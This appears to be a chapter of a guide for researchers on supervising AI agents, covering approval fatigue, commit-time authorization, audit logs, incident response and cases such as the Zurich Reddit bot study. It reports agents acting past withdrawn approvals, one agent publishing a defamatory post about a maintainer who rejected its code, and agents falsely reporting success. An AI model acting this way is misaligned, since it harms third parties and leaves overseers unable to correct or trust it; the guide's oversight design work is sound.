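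In an experiment that gives clearer evidence, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

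Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so a researcher might well be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a change to its own product. The commands in the test were obviously dangerous, and a classifier may miss less obvious harm, such as the deletion of a harmless-looking folder that contains the only copy of a student's measurements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

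People did better when approval requests were fewer and in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the request. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because going beyond a request isn't always dangerous. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would regret.

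Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw. Yan added extra participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little. The result is still a reason to be wary of policies that consist mostly of "ask". If the postdoc never wants the agent to change permissions on shared storage, she should block that instead of relying on herself to refuse each time.

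Some users also switch permission prompts off altogether, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A "don't ask again" button treats approval as a settled preference. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approval this way, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline.

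### A day with 200 actions

Sorting actions by consequence can help a reviewer catch more of the harmful ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose the postdoc's agent takes 200 actions in a day, of which 20 are consequential by the four questions, and four of those 20 are harmful. If she reviews all 200, she gets tired and catches 40% of the harmful ones, compared with 90% if she reviews only the 20 and reads them properly.

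| What she reviews | Requests | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 |
| The 20 consequential actions | 20 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| The same, but sorting misses one harmful action | 19 | 1 + (3 × 0.1) = 1.3 |

Sorting also saves time. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each of 200 requests needs 50 minutes. If sorting leaves only 20 for her to review, she can spend a full minute on each and finish in 20 minutes.

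Each harmful action that the sorting misses adds 0.9 to the number that get through. With two misses the total is 2.2, still slightly better than reviewing everything, but with three it is 3.1. Yan built a classifier that labelled tools by their consequences, and in a simulation it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, though the test set included many deliberately difficult tools. If the postdoc's sorting missed harmful actions at that rate, an average of about 0.9 a day would get through. She can limit the damage by keeping snapshots of everything the agent may change without asking.

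The 90% figure is the most doubtful assumption. With the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment (5% late in a session and 17% early on), 3.8 harmful actions would get through if she reviewed everything and 3.3 if she reviewed only the 20. Asking her less often would help, but not nearly enough, so she also needs requests that she can judge.

### Requests that nobody can judge

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context. Most show the raw command on a single line. A programmer may be able to judge that command, but a principal investigator who hasn't written code in ten years probably can't.

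Even an expert can't always tell from a command what it will do. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary command that builds a program can also read the user's SSH key and change her settings if one of the program's components is malicious. Similarly, the postdoc can't tell from a request to run `python clean.py` which files the script will clean.

A better approval request would describe the action's effect, for example "delete 312 files from the shared results folder, last backup nine days ago". Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can reverse an action and how. The software should work out those details rather than relying on the agent's description, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will describe its action wrongly too.

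Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets the user review an agent's changes before they affect the original files. It keeps the changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can also see what each command altered and return to an earlier state. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. This approach works very well for editing and deleting files, but it can't take back an email or anything else that has already left the machine.

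A refusal can be unclear too. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether this was consistent with his refusals. Most approval prompts offer the same button for refusing to let the agent open a password file and for refusing any action that needs the password.

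### Approvals that go out of date

Suppose the postdoc reads a script and approves the job at two o'clock, but the job waits in the queue until four. Meanwhile the agent edits the script to fix an unrelated warning, or a colleague moves new measurements into the folder that the script clears. Her decision was sound when she made it, but the job will now do something she didn't approve. An expiring token doesn't solve this, because it may still be valid at four.

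*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published security advisories for three agent products, each describing a case where an approval did not cover what the agent did. In 12, the approval never matched the action, for instance because the screen had left out some of the command's arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after a later change, such as a rewritten script. The advisories illustrate how approvals fail, but 13 of the 17 concern a single product, OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

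Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, in which the service that makes a change checks the approval at the moment of the change. The check has five parts:

- Someone has approved this exact action and has not withdrawn the approval.
- The facts on which the approval depended, such as the version of a file, are still true.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- The target, operation and content match what the person approved.
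- Nobody has cancelled or replaced the branch of work that the action belongs to.

A single approval has to meet all five conditions. Suppose the postdoc approves a change to version 7 of a record, and the record then moves to version 8. She approves the change again for version 8, then withdraws that approval. A poorly designed check could combine the first approval, which she never withdrew, with the version number from the second, and allow the change even though no approval for version 8 is in force.

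The service also has to check the approval and act in a single indivisible step, or the approval could lapse after the check but before the action. If one service stores the approvals and another the data, the approval service issues a single-use permit that expires. This leaves a small gap, because a permit issued before an approval is withdrawn can still be used until it expires.

Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks in which, partway through, someone withdrew an approval or a relevant fact changed. The agents had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each model had 36 runs of each kind, although Claude Fable 5's provider refused some of its runs.

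| Model | Unauthorised changes with no notice | With a notice | With a tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

In many of the runs without notice, the agent had no way to find out about the withdrawal. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 still made 22 unauthorised changes when it could have checked. The stronger models respected a withdrawal once they were notified, but only GPT-5.6 Sol consistently checked for one. If the postdoc changes her mind, she should tell the agent directly, and the service still needs to enforce her decision in case her message arrives too late.

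The protected version of the service allowed no unauthorised changes. This follows from its design, since it applied the same rule that the study used for scoring. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models tried to publish code after someone had withdrawn approval. A service that checked only the state of the files accepted all 12 attempts, while the protected service accepted none. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, the agent then published to a separate test area, the alternative named in its instructions, so a refusal need not stop the work.

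The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the record's version had changed. A group whose agents all edit one shared spreadsheet would therefore get a stream of new approval requests, and approval fatigue would return. The method also depends on someone listing every fact that matters to an approval.

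Few services that research groups use offer such a check today. The postdoc can get part of the benefit by copying an approved script to a folder that the agent can't change and submitting that copy. If the data change, she can also cancel approved jobs that are still waiting.

### Asking for evidence from outside

A person who approves an action often has to take someone's word for the facts behind it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring agents to collect independent evidence before any irreversible act. The proposal is based on how institutions control powerful professionals. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a check for interactions with other medicines, but nobody has to inspect the doctor's reasoning.

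The agent has no power to carry out the action itself. The process works like this:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central service gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent contacts the independent sources, each of which checks one fact and signs a statement carrying that number and an expiry time.
3. The central service verifies the signatures, numbers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. It refuses unless the rule is satisfied.
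4. It carries out the action or issues a narrow permit for it, and records the decision in a log that reveals any later alteration.

In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, an agent can release a program only if the tests pass, two people have approved the code and a scan finds no serious vulnerabilities. Human approval is one piece of evidence among several, and the reviewers don't have to verify the test results themselves. For the postdoc's repository, the rule could require a scan that finds no participant identifiers, a successful run of the analysis on made-up data and her approval of that exact version.

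Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept but reports no trial with working agents, so the design is supported only by argument and by its resemblance to older institutions. Setting it up would take more effort than most groups could justify for routine work. Someone must also still decide which actions are high-risk, because the design controls only those. A source can sign a false statement, and a fact can change before its statement expires, though a short expiry time reduces this second risk.

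An action can also be wrong even when the evidence for it is correct. An agent that has misunderstood its task can gather every required signature for something the postdoc never wanted, or cause harm through several steps that are each acceptable. A scan can establish that the repository contains no participant identifiers, but not whether the partner university is ready for its method to become public.

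## Letting an agent contact people, submit papers, place orders or run instruments

The postdoc can approve an email before her agent sends it, but she can't consent for the person who receives it. She also can't consent for a reviewer who spends an evening on a paper the agent wrote, or for a volunteer who has to read code changes the agent proposed.

The agent also takes these actions in her university's name. A message from her university address looks as if staff wrote it, a paper lists the university beside its authors, and an order placed through the purchasing system uses the university's money. People who object may not know who runs the agent, so they will often complain to the university.

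Most messages an agent sends don't need permission. Co-authors expect to hear from each other and welcome new figures, whoever drafted the email. Asking permission matters when recipients would act differently if they knew an agent was involved, or when the venue receiving the agent's work has rules against it. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, much of the later trouble depended on whether anyone had asked.

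### AI-written papers at a conference workshop

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. Its AI system wrote the papers from title to references, and people only set the broad topic and chose which papers to submit. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (Sakana AI, 2025) reports that the conference leadership and workshop organisers agreed to the experiment. The institutional review board of the University of British Columbia, whose researchers took part, approved it. The company discussed the number of papers with the organisers to avoid overburdening reviewers. Everyone also agreed to withdraw any paper that passed peer review, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-written papers belong in the same venues as other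 work.

One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. Scientific American also reports that the organisers gave permission and that none of the papers stayed in the conference after review.

It is less clear whether the reviewers agreed. According to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025), Sakana obtained their consent. In its own account, Sakana says only that the reviewers knew that 3 of the workshop's 43 papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones. It doesn't mention whether they could decline, and if they couldn't, telling them about the experiment didn't give them a choice.

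Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, also had AI-generated studies in ICLR workshops that year. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that neither had informed the conference or obtained reviewers' consent, and several academics publicly accused them of using peer review for publicity.

A company that submits AI-written papers without asking takes up time that reviewers, who are usually unpaid, offered for something else. *The AI Scientist-v2*, the technical paper on Sakana's system, acknowledges that checking AI output takes a lot of time. The companies could argue that anyone may submit a paper and that reviewers should judge it on its merits. A reviewer who knows that a machine wrote a paper may mark it down for that reason, a risk that Sakana also raises. Sakana's arrangement largely dealt with this risk, because reviewers knew about the experiment but not which papers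 were part of it.

### AI-written comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested how persuasive language models are by posting AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that for each post the system produced 16 candidate replies, ranked them with a language model, and posted the top one after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the user's earlier posts.

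*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the researchers told the forum's moderators they had read every AI-generated comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments. If the researchers did check them all, a person approved every external action in the study, but nobody on the forum had agreed to take part.

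The check also seems to have let through many false statements. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% contained a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a counsellor for abuse victims. A reviewer who checks only whether a comment could hurt someone may approve false claims like these, which a check for truth would rule out.

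The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The study could not follow the last piece of advice because the forum banned undisclosed AI content, but the committee's advice was not legally binding. The researchers, however, quoted by Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, maintained that the committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical.

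404 Media also published one of the study's prompts, which contained the false claim that the users had given informed consent and an instruction not to worry about ethics. The model had no way to check the claim. Researchers therefore cannot treat an agent's compliance as evidence that anyone has consented.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, then told the forum on 26 April. They said they would have refused if asked. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers had decided by 30 April not to publish,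 and that they later apologised and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand.

The university had to deal with much of this. A data protection official told Swissinfo that she would have to find out whether the university or individual researchers had conducted the study before she could decide whom to investigate.

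The researchers' best defence is that people behave differently when they know a machine is trying to persuade them, and that real manipulators won't ask for consent. Some ethicists accept part of this. Angeliki Kerasidou of the University of Oxford told Ho that deception can be justified where research has high social value, though she described informed consent as a cornerstone of research ethics. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst is stricter, arguing in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants have to know about potential risks even when they are low.

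But the defence explains only why the researchers didn't tell individual users. They could have asked the moderators in confidence, and one moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who approach it first. The moderators would probably have refused this design, but that is a poor reason for not asking, and the researchers lost the results anyway.

### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

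Matplotlib is a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project had reserved that task for human contributors.

The agent then published a blog post about Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he recounts that it had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online.

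The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh published. The operator had set up the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and had told it to blog often about its work. It ran on OpenClaw, the framework that Shapira and colleagues used. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, nobody ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. The operator then left the agent running for six more days.

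The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's private data but not the people the agent wrote about. Its instruction file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The file also included an instruction not to be an asshole, which was clearly not enough.

The operator's statement is hard to verify. Shambaugh, who was the target, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The post was public and could have damaged his reputation whoever was behind it. The technology site Ars Technica later made matters worse with an article on the affair. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*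 reports that the article contained AI-fabricated quotes and that the site withdrew it.

Nobody at Matplotlib had agreed to deal with an unsupervised agent. The project already required a person who understood the change to vouch for any new code. The operator let the agent "blog frequently", perhaps as a convenient way to follow its progress, but a public log is a form of publishing. If the postdoc wants a log, she can have the agent write it to a private file. She should reply herself if another project rejects her agent's code.

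### What an agent may submit

Venues for research papers mostly regulate what authors submit, while some software projects also regulate who or what submits it.

arXiv, the main server for unreviewed papers in several sciences, announced penalties for careless AI use in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents however they were produced, in a statement quoted by FlowingData (2026). The penalty is a one-year ban if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a model's output. After that, AlternativeTo, a software news site, reports, their papers must first be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Authors can appeal.

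Researchers who study misconduct welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). An invented reference is easy to prove because nobody can find the paper it cites, but an agent's description of the wrong statistical model looks like an ordinary mistake.

The words "each author" matter to the postdoc because her co-authors at the partner university could also face a ban if her agent adds a made-up reference to the joint paper and she doesn't notice. They agreed to write a paper with her, but they may not have known that they were vouching for her agent.

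Conference penalties can also affect co-authors who did nothing wrong. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that the 2026 conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without review because 398 reviewers who were also submitting papers had broken AI-use rules they had explicitly agreed to. An author could lose a paper because of how a co-author reviewed someone else's. In its response to AI-generated papers in 2026, ICLR said it was preparing severe penalties for authors who submit several slightly different versions of one paper. An agent that resubmits after an error message could do this without anyone intending it.

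| Where | What the rule forbids | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Model output that the authors have not checked | Answer for everything in the paper |
| ICLR | Several near-identical versions of one paper | Acknowledge and cite related submissions |
| Matplotlib | Agents that open issues, propose code or comment | Understand and verify the change, and disclose AI use |
| NumPy | AI-generated comments and descriptions of changes | Be able to explain the code, and disclose AI use |
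| The Carpentries | Any contribution by an agent | Make the contribution personally |

Three software projects that serve researchers restrict AI contributions. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* warns that the project may ban people who harm it through irresponsible AI use. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, Python's basic library for numerical work, lets contributors submit AI-written code if they understand it and describe it in their own words. The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to scientists, excludes agents in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* because they are a security risk and remove human involvement after the initial set-up. The policy exempts the organisation's own automated checks.

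These bans also turn away good fixes from well-supervised agents, but maintainers can't easily tell which agents are well supervised without spending time on every proposal. The postdoc can comply without losing much by letting her agent draft a fix, then testing it, writing the description and submitting it herself. NumPy allows this, and Matplotlib usually does too, except when the contributor couldn't have solved the problem without AI.

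A person who signs for an agent's paper also needs records to check it against. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Twenty of them (83%) released their code, but only nine (38%) released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and consists mostly of systems for AI research. Still, if the postdoc's agent reruns an analysis 15 times and reports the best result, the finished script won't show the other 14 runs. Her co-authors need a list of every run before they agree to submit.

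### Running instruments

An agent that runs an instrument can use up the only sample or injure someone. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the first AI control of laboratory equipment to 1990, and defines a self-driving laboratory as one that chooses, runs and analyses experiments within a defined domain. Those limits make the laboratory safer because its engineers know in advance which settings it can choose. A general-purpose agent has no such limits unless someone builds them. King warns that AI could link scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

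The US Department of Energy runs accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers that visiting scientists can use. In January 2026, 100 people from eight of its facilities and two allied ones met at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to discuss agents. Hellert, Abramov and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for User Facilities*, report broad agreement on a "co-pilot" model, in which agents recommend and people approve any step with serious consequences. In practice this means the following:

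- By default the agent can read data, logs and settings but can't change them.
- It first produces a complete plan, which it may test in a simulation of the instrument.
- A person approves the plan before the agent carries out any of it.
- The agent never has more rights than the visiting scientist it works for, and its access ends with that scientist's allotted time on the instrument.
- The systems that protect people and hardware stay separate from the AI.

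This judgement comes from people who know the machines rather than from a trial. Some of the facilities already automate narrow tasks. For example, Diamond Light Source, the UK's national X-ray facility, has a system that scans crystals with about 98% accuracy. That may be good enough when an error wastes a few minutes of scanning, but not when an error could damage a detector that takes months to replace.

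The participants also identified two problems that weaken the co-pilot model. Operators who rely on automation may forget how to run the machine by hand, and visitors with little training often work at night, when few staff are present. In both cases, the person approving a plan may not recognise that it is bad. Even skilled testers refused few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, described in the previous section, so a facility needs protection that still works after someone approves a bad plan.

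Equipment interlocks provide some of that protection by making a dangerous operation physically impossible while some condition holds. For example, a centrifuge won't spin with its lid open, and an X-ray shutter won't open while the door to the experimental room is unlocked. Interlocks work whether the command came from a scientist, an agent or a faulty program. Limits written into the agent's instructions and software settings that the agent can change are not interlocks. If an instrument has a maintenance mode that overrides its interlocks, the agent should not have the credential for it.

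Interlocks guard against the hazards that engineers foresaw, mainly those to people and equipment, but they don't protect the experiment. An agent could heat a patient's last blood sample to 60 degrees without exceeding any limit on the heater. If a sample can't be replaced, a person should compare the plan with the label on the tube before the run begins.

### Ordering materials

Suppose the postdoc's group wants to confirm a genetic finding in stored blood samples, and she asks the agent to order the chemicals and short pieces of custom DNA. An order is a contract between the supplier and the university, so by clicking "accept" the agent may agree to terms that the postdoc has no authority to accept.

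Spending limits are the simplest check, but they need to cover totals as well as single orders. For example, an agent with a limit of $500 per order might try to buy chemicals for $420. The supplier's website doesn't show a confirmation, so the agent places the same order six times. Each order is within the limit, but together they cost $2,520. An additional limit of $1,000 a month would allow only the first two orders, because a third would bring the total to $1,260. The monthly limit would also stop the agent from splitting a $1,200 purchase into three $400 orders to get around the per-order limit.

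A simpler arrangement is for the agent to fill the basket and a person to place the order. Purchasing takes a researcher a few minutes a week, so the group loses little time. The person placing the order should also be able to see recent orders, because a duplicate looks reasonable on its own.

Universities and suppliers screen each other. The university checks that a supplier is genuine and that trading with it is allowed, which protects against fake shops that an agent might find through a web search. The agent should therefore choose only from the university's list of approved suppliers, and a person should confirm any change to a supplier's bank details.

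Suppliers of hazardous materials also check their customers. Many companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and confirm that the customer has a legitimate use for it. If something looks suspicious, the company may email the laboratory to ask what the DNA is for. An agent with access to the mailbox could send a plausible answer, and the company would believe a scientist had written it. The screening depends on a responsible person answering, so the agent should forward these questions to that person instead of replying.

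Biosafety approval covers particular organisms, procedures, rooms and people. A purchasing system can ask for an approval number before it accepts an order for biological material, but an agent may be able to copy the number from an old form, so someone who knows the experiment has to check that the approval covers this material and this use. A change in scale, such as growing an organism in a large tank instead of a flask, may also require a new decision from the committee. The participants at the Berkeley workshop recommended developing agents that check projects against chemical and biological safety rules. Such agents could find mismatches that a busy committee would miss, but they shouldn't be able to approve anything.

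An order is often easier to reverse than an email, since many suppliers will cancel before dispatch. After that it depends on the material. A laboratory may be able to return an unopened box of gloves, but not an enzyme that has to stay frozen.

### One email and one paper

In the invented case, the agent's email with the new figures also reached an outsider. Suppose the joint paper is finished a month later and the agent fills in the arXiv submission form. The postdoc should read both the email and the form, each one before the agent sends it.

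She also has to decide how much to disclose. If every email ends with the same sentence about AI, people will stop reading it, and nobody needs to know that software corrected her spelling. But her co-authors will rely on these figures, so they should know who produced and checked them. She could write:

> My AI agent reran the analysis and drafted this message. I have checked the figures against the job's output. I read replies to this address myself, so please tell me if anything looks wrong.

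The last sentence has to be true. If the agent answers her mail, a co-author who reports an error may get a reply from the same agent that made it.

| Check | The email with the figures | The submission to arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Compare every address with the author list, not with the last thread, and remove the outsider | Confirm the server, the subject section and the venue's current rules on AI |
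| Authority | Confirm that she may share these results with everyone on the list, and that the partners' conditions allow this use of the agent | Get every co-author's written agreement to this exact version and to submitting it now, and check the data provider's publication terms |
| Content | Open each attachment, look for individual participants' data and delete quoted messages that the recipients don't need | Look up every reference, compare the numbers with the saved output and have a named author check each section |
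| Disclosure | State what the agent did and who checked it | Describe the agent's part in the paper, in the form the venue requires, and show the wording to all the authors |
| Recall | Set a ten-minute delay before sending, because she can't retrieve the message once it reaches another university | Leave the form as a draft and submit it herself, because earlier versions stay public even if the authors later withdraw the paper |

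## Keeping records, handling incidents and deciding who is responsible

An email can go wrong even when the postdoc has approved it. Suppose the partner university has let her agent read its emails about the paper but not the draft. She blocked the agent's access to the draft's folder but overlooked an old email in the project mailbox with the draft attached.

She approves a message that sends one file of figures to the co-authors' mailing list. The mail server refuses it because the list doesn't accept the project's address. The agent finds a list with a similar name, which reaches everyone in a larger research consortium. It forwards the partners' whole email thread there, with the figures and the draft attached. The harness treats this as a retry of the message she approved and doesn't prompt her again. The agent then reports that the co-authors have the figures.

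### What the log must hold

An audit log should let someone who wasn't there work out what the agent did, on whose authority and with what result. For this email, the log needs six kinds of entry.

| What the log holds | Entry for the email |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The postdoc, 15:58: "Send the new figures to the co-authors" |
| Data read | Nine messages in the project mailbox, one with the draft attached |
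| Tool call | 16:04, figures to the co-authors' list, refused. 16:05, thread, figures and draft to the consortium list |
| Credential used | The agent's token for the project mailbox |
| Approver | The postdoc, 16:03, for one message to the co-authors' list with one attachment |
| Resulting state | The mail server accepted the second message for 43 addresses |

The sent folder would show only the second message. Only the approval entry would show that the postdoc had agreed to something else. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a similar example, in which a policy check blocks an agent's first email and a person approves a changed version. They observe that current logs rarely represent retries and approvals as separate steps. An auditor can't decide whether the agent kept to the rules if the log omits what the person approved, however many other events it contains.

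Even an entry that reads "approved" may not record enough. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, also keeps the prompt that the approver saw. With that prompt, the group could check whether the harness showed the postdoc the attachments. The design identifies what the agent read by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Surapani and colleagues add the chain of delegation at the time of each call, which matters when one agent starts another.

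Designers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* records only the action the model proposed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record the reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. The reasoning might help explain why the agent chose the consortium list, but it is generated text and may not reflect what produced the action. It may also repeat confidential material the agent has just read. A group that can't keep everything should secure the record of actions first.

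### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

The postdoc learns of the mistake from a puzzled recipient, because her agent reported success. Agents in the tests described earlier also often left harm out of their reports. The saved conversation is better evidence than the agent's final message, but it is usually stored in her home directory, where an agent running under her account may be able to change it.

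She therefore needs records from systems the agent doesn't control, such as the mail server, the job scheduler and the repository host. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking agents' reports against system logs, denying agents write access to logs, and requiring a person's approval before any log is deleted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sensibly adds that wherever the word "verified" appears in a record, it should be accompanied by who or what did the checking, on what evidence, and how separate the checker was from the agent.

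Nian and colleagues grade logs by how well they resist tampering. The lowest grade is ordinary files, which anyone with access can edit unnoticed. Append-only logs come next. They accept new entries but don't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, so if someone changes entry 5, it no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 6. An agent that could rewrite the whole file could recompute every later fingerprint, so someone has to keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere. The top grade adds digital signatures, which outsiders can check without trusting the original system.

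None of these grades shows that an entry was true when the program wrote it. They do add little delay. Nian and colleagues cite tests in which a program that checks each tool call and writes signed, chained records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. For most research groups, setting up such a program is harder than running it. A workable substitute is to ask IT to copy the agent's logs, as it works, to a server where neither the agent nor the postdoc can edit them.

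### A second store of confidential material

A complete log of this incident would contain another copy of the draft, the partners' emails and 43 people's addresses. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a log is a high-value target, since it may hold the full task, personal data and details of the agent's tokens. The staff who read logs may not have permission to read the draft. If the partners ask the postdoc to delete their work, a copy will also remain in the log.

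A group can reduce this by logging a file's name, version and fingerprint instead of its contents. The group can later use the fingerprint to prove which version was sent, as long as somebody still has the file to compare. A fingerprint doesn't hide short items such as sample numbers, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of all possible numbers and look for a match. The log should leave such items out or encrypt them.

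Fingerprints can't replace all full records, though. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) points out that a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice from the same input, so investigators need the original output. One compromise is to keep a short index of actions for years and the full transcripts for perhaps 90 days, in a folder that two named people can open. The group should keep transcripts that support a published result for as long as its other research records.

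*When Agents Act Unwatched* also proposes giving different readers different views of the record. An auditor might see credentials and software versions, while an affected person would see only the action that involved them, the reason given for it, who is responsible and what remedy they have. The partners could then learn what happened to their draft without reading the rest of the postdoc's project.

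### Six steps after the email

1. Stop the agent. The postdoc pauses the program and any scheduled runs or helper agents. She doesn't ask it to clean up, because it might send more email or delete evidence. She tries to recall the message at once, as the UK's data protection regulator advises in ICO's *Common data protection mistakes and how to fix them*.
2. Revoke its credentials. She cancels the token for the project mailbox, including any refresh token, and the agent's other tokens until she knows what it did with them.
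3. Preserve the logs. She copies the conversation, the agent's memory and its settings to a place it can't reach. She asks IT to save the mail server's records and the consortium list's membership as it stood at 16:05.
4. Find what left and to whom. The draft went to 43 addresses, 12 of them outside the university, and the list may keep a web archive. The agent also read the attachment, so the model provider received the draft, which the partners had refused to allow. That earlier disclosure is easy to miss because nobody complained about it.
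5. Notify the data owners and the institution. She tells the partners, her principal investigator and IT security the same day, before she has every answer.
6. Repair. The list's owner removes the archived copy, and the postdoc asks recipients to delete theirs. Before the agent runs again, she removes the old attachment and limits its mail to named addresses. She also makes every retry to a new address need fresh approval.

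Security advice differs on whether to preserve evidence or stop the harm first. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, so that the response doesn't destroy evidence. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping ongoing harm first and keeping containment reversible. For a research group, stopping the agent first is the better rule, because a running agent can keep sending emails while someone copies files. Pausing an agent also destroys much less evidence than resetting it. The Coalition lists resetting an agent's memory as a containment measure, but this should wait until someone has copied the memory.

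Recalling an email often fails outside the sender's own mail system. The University of Sussex tells staff to write to anyone who received an email by mistake and ask them to delete it from their inbox, sent and deleted folders and confirm that they have done so. These confirmations let the partners track who has answered and who hasn't, but they can't prove that nobody read the draft.

### Who has to be told, and how soon

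The duty described earlier to report unapproved uploads of non-public data to an AI tool comes from Purdue University's *Artificial Intelligence Use (VII.A.5)* (2025), which explains that prompt reports allow timely investigation and containment. If the university had approved the agent for the emails but not for the draft, the postdoc would have to report that the draft went to the model. This clause doesn't cover the email to the consortium, although other university rules might.

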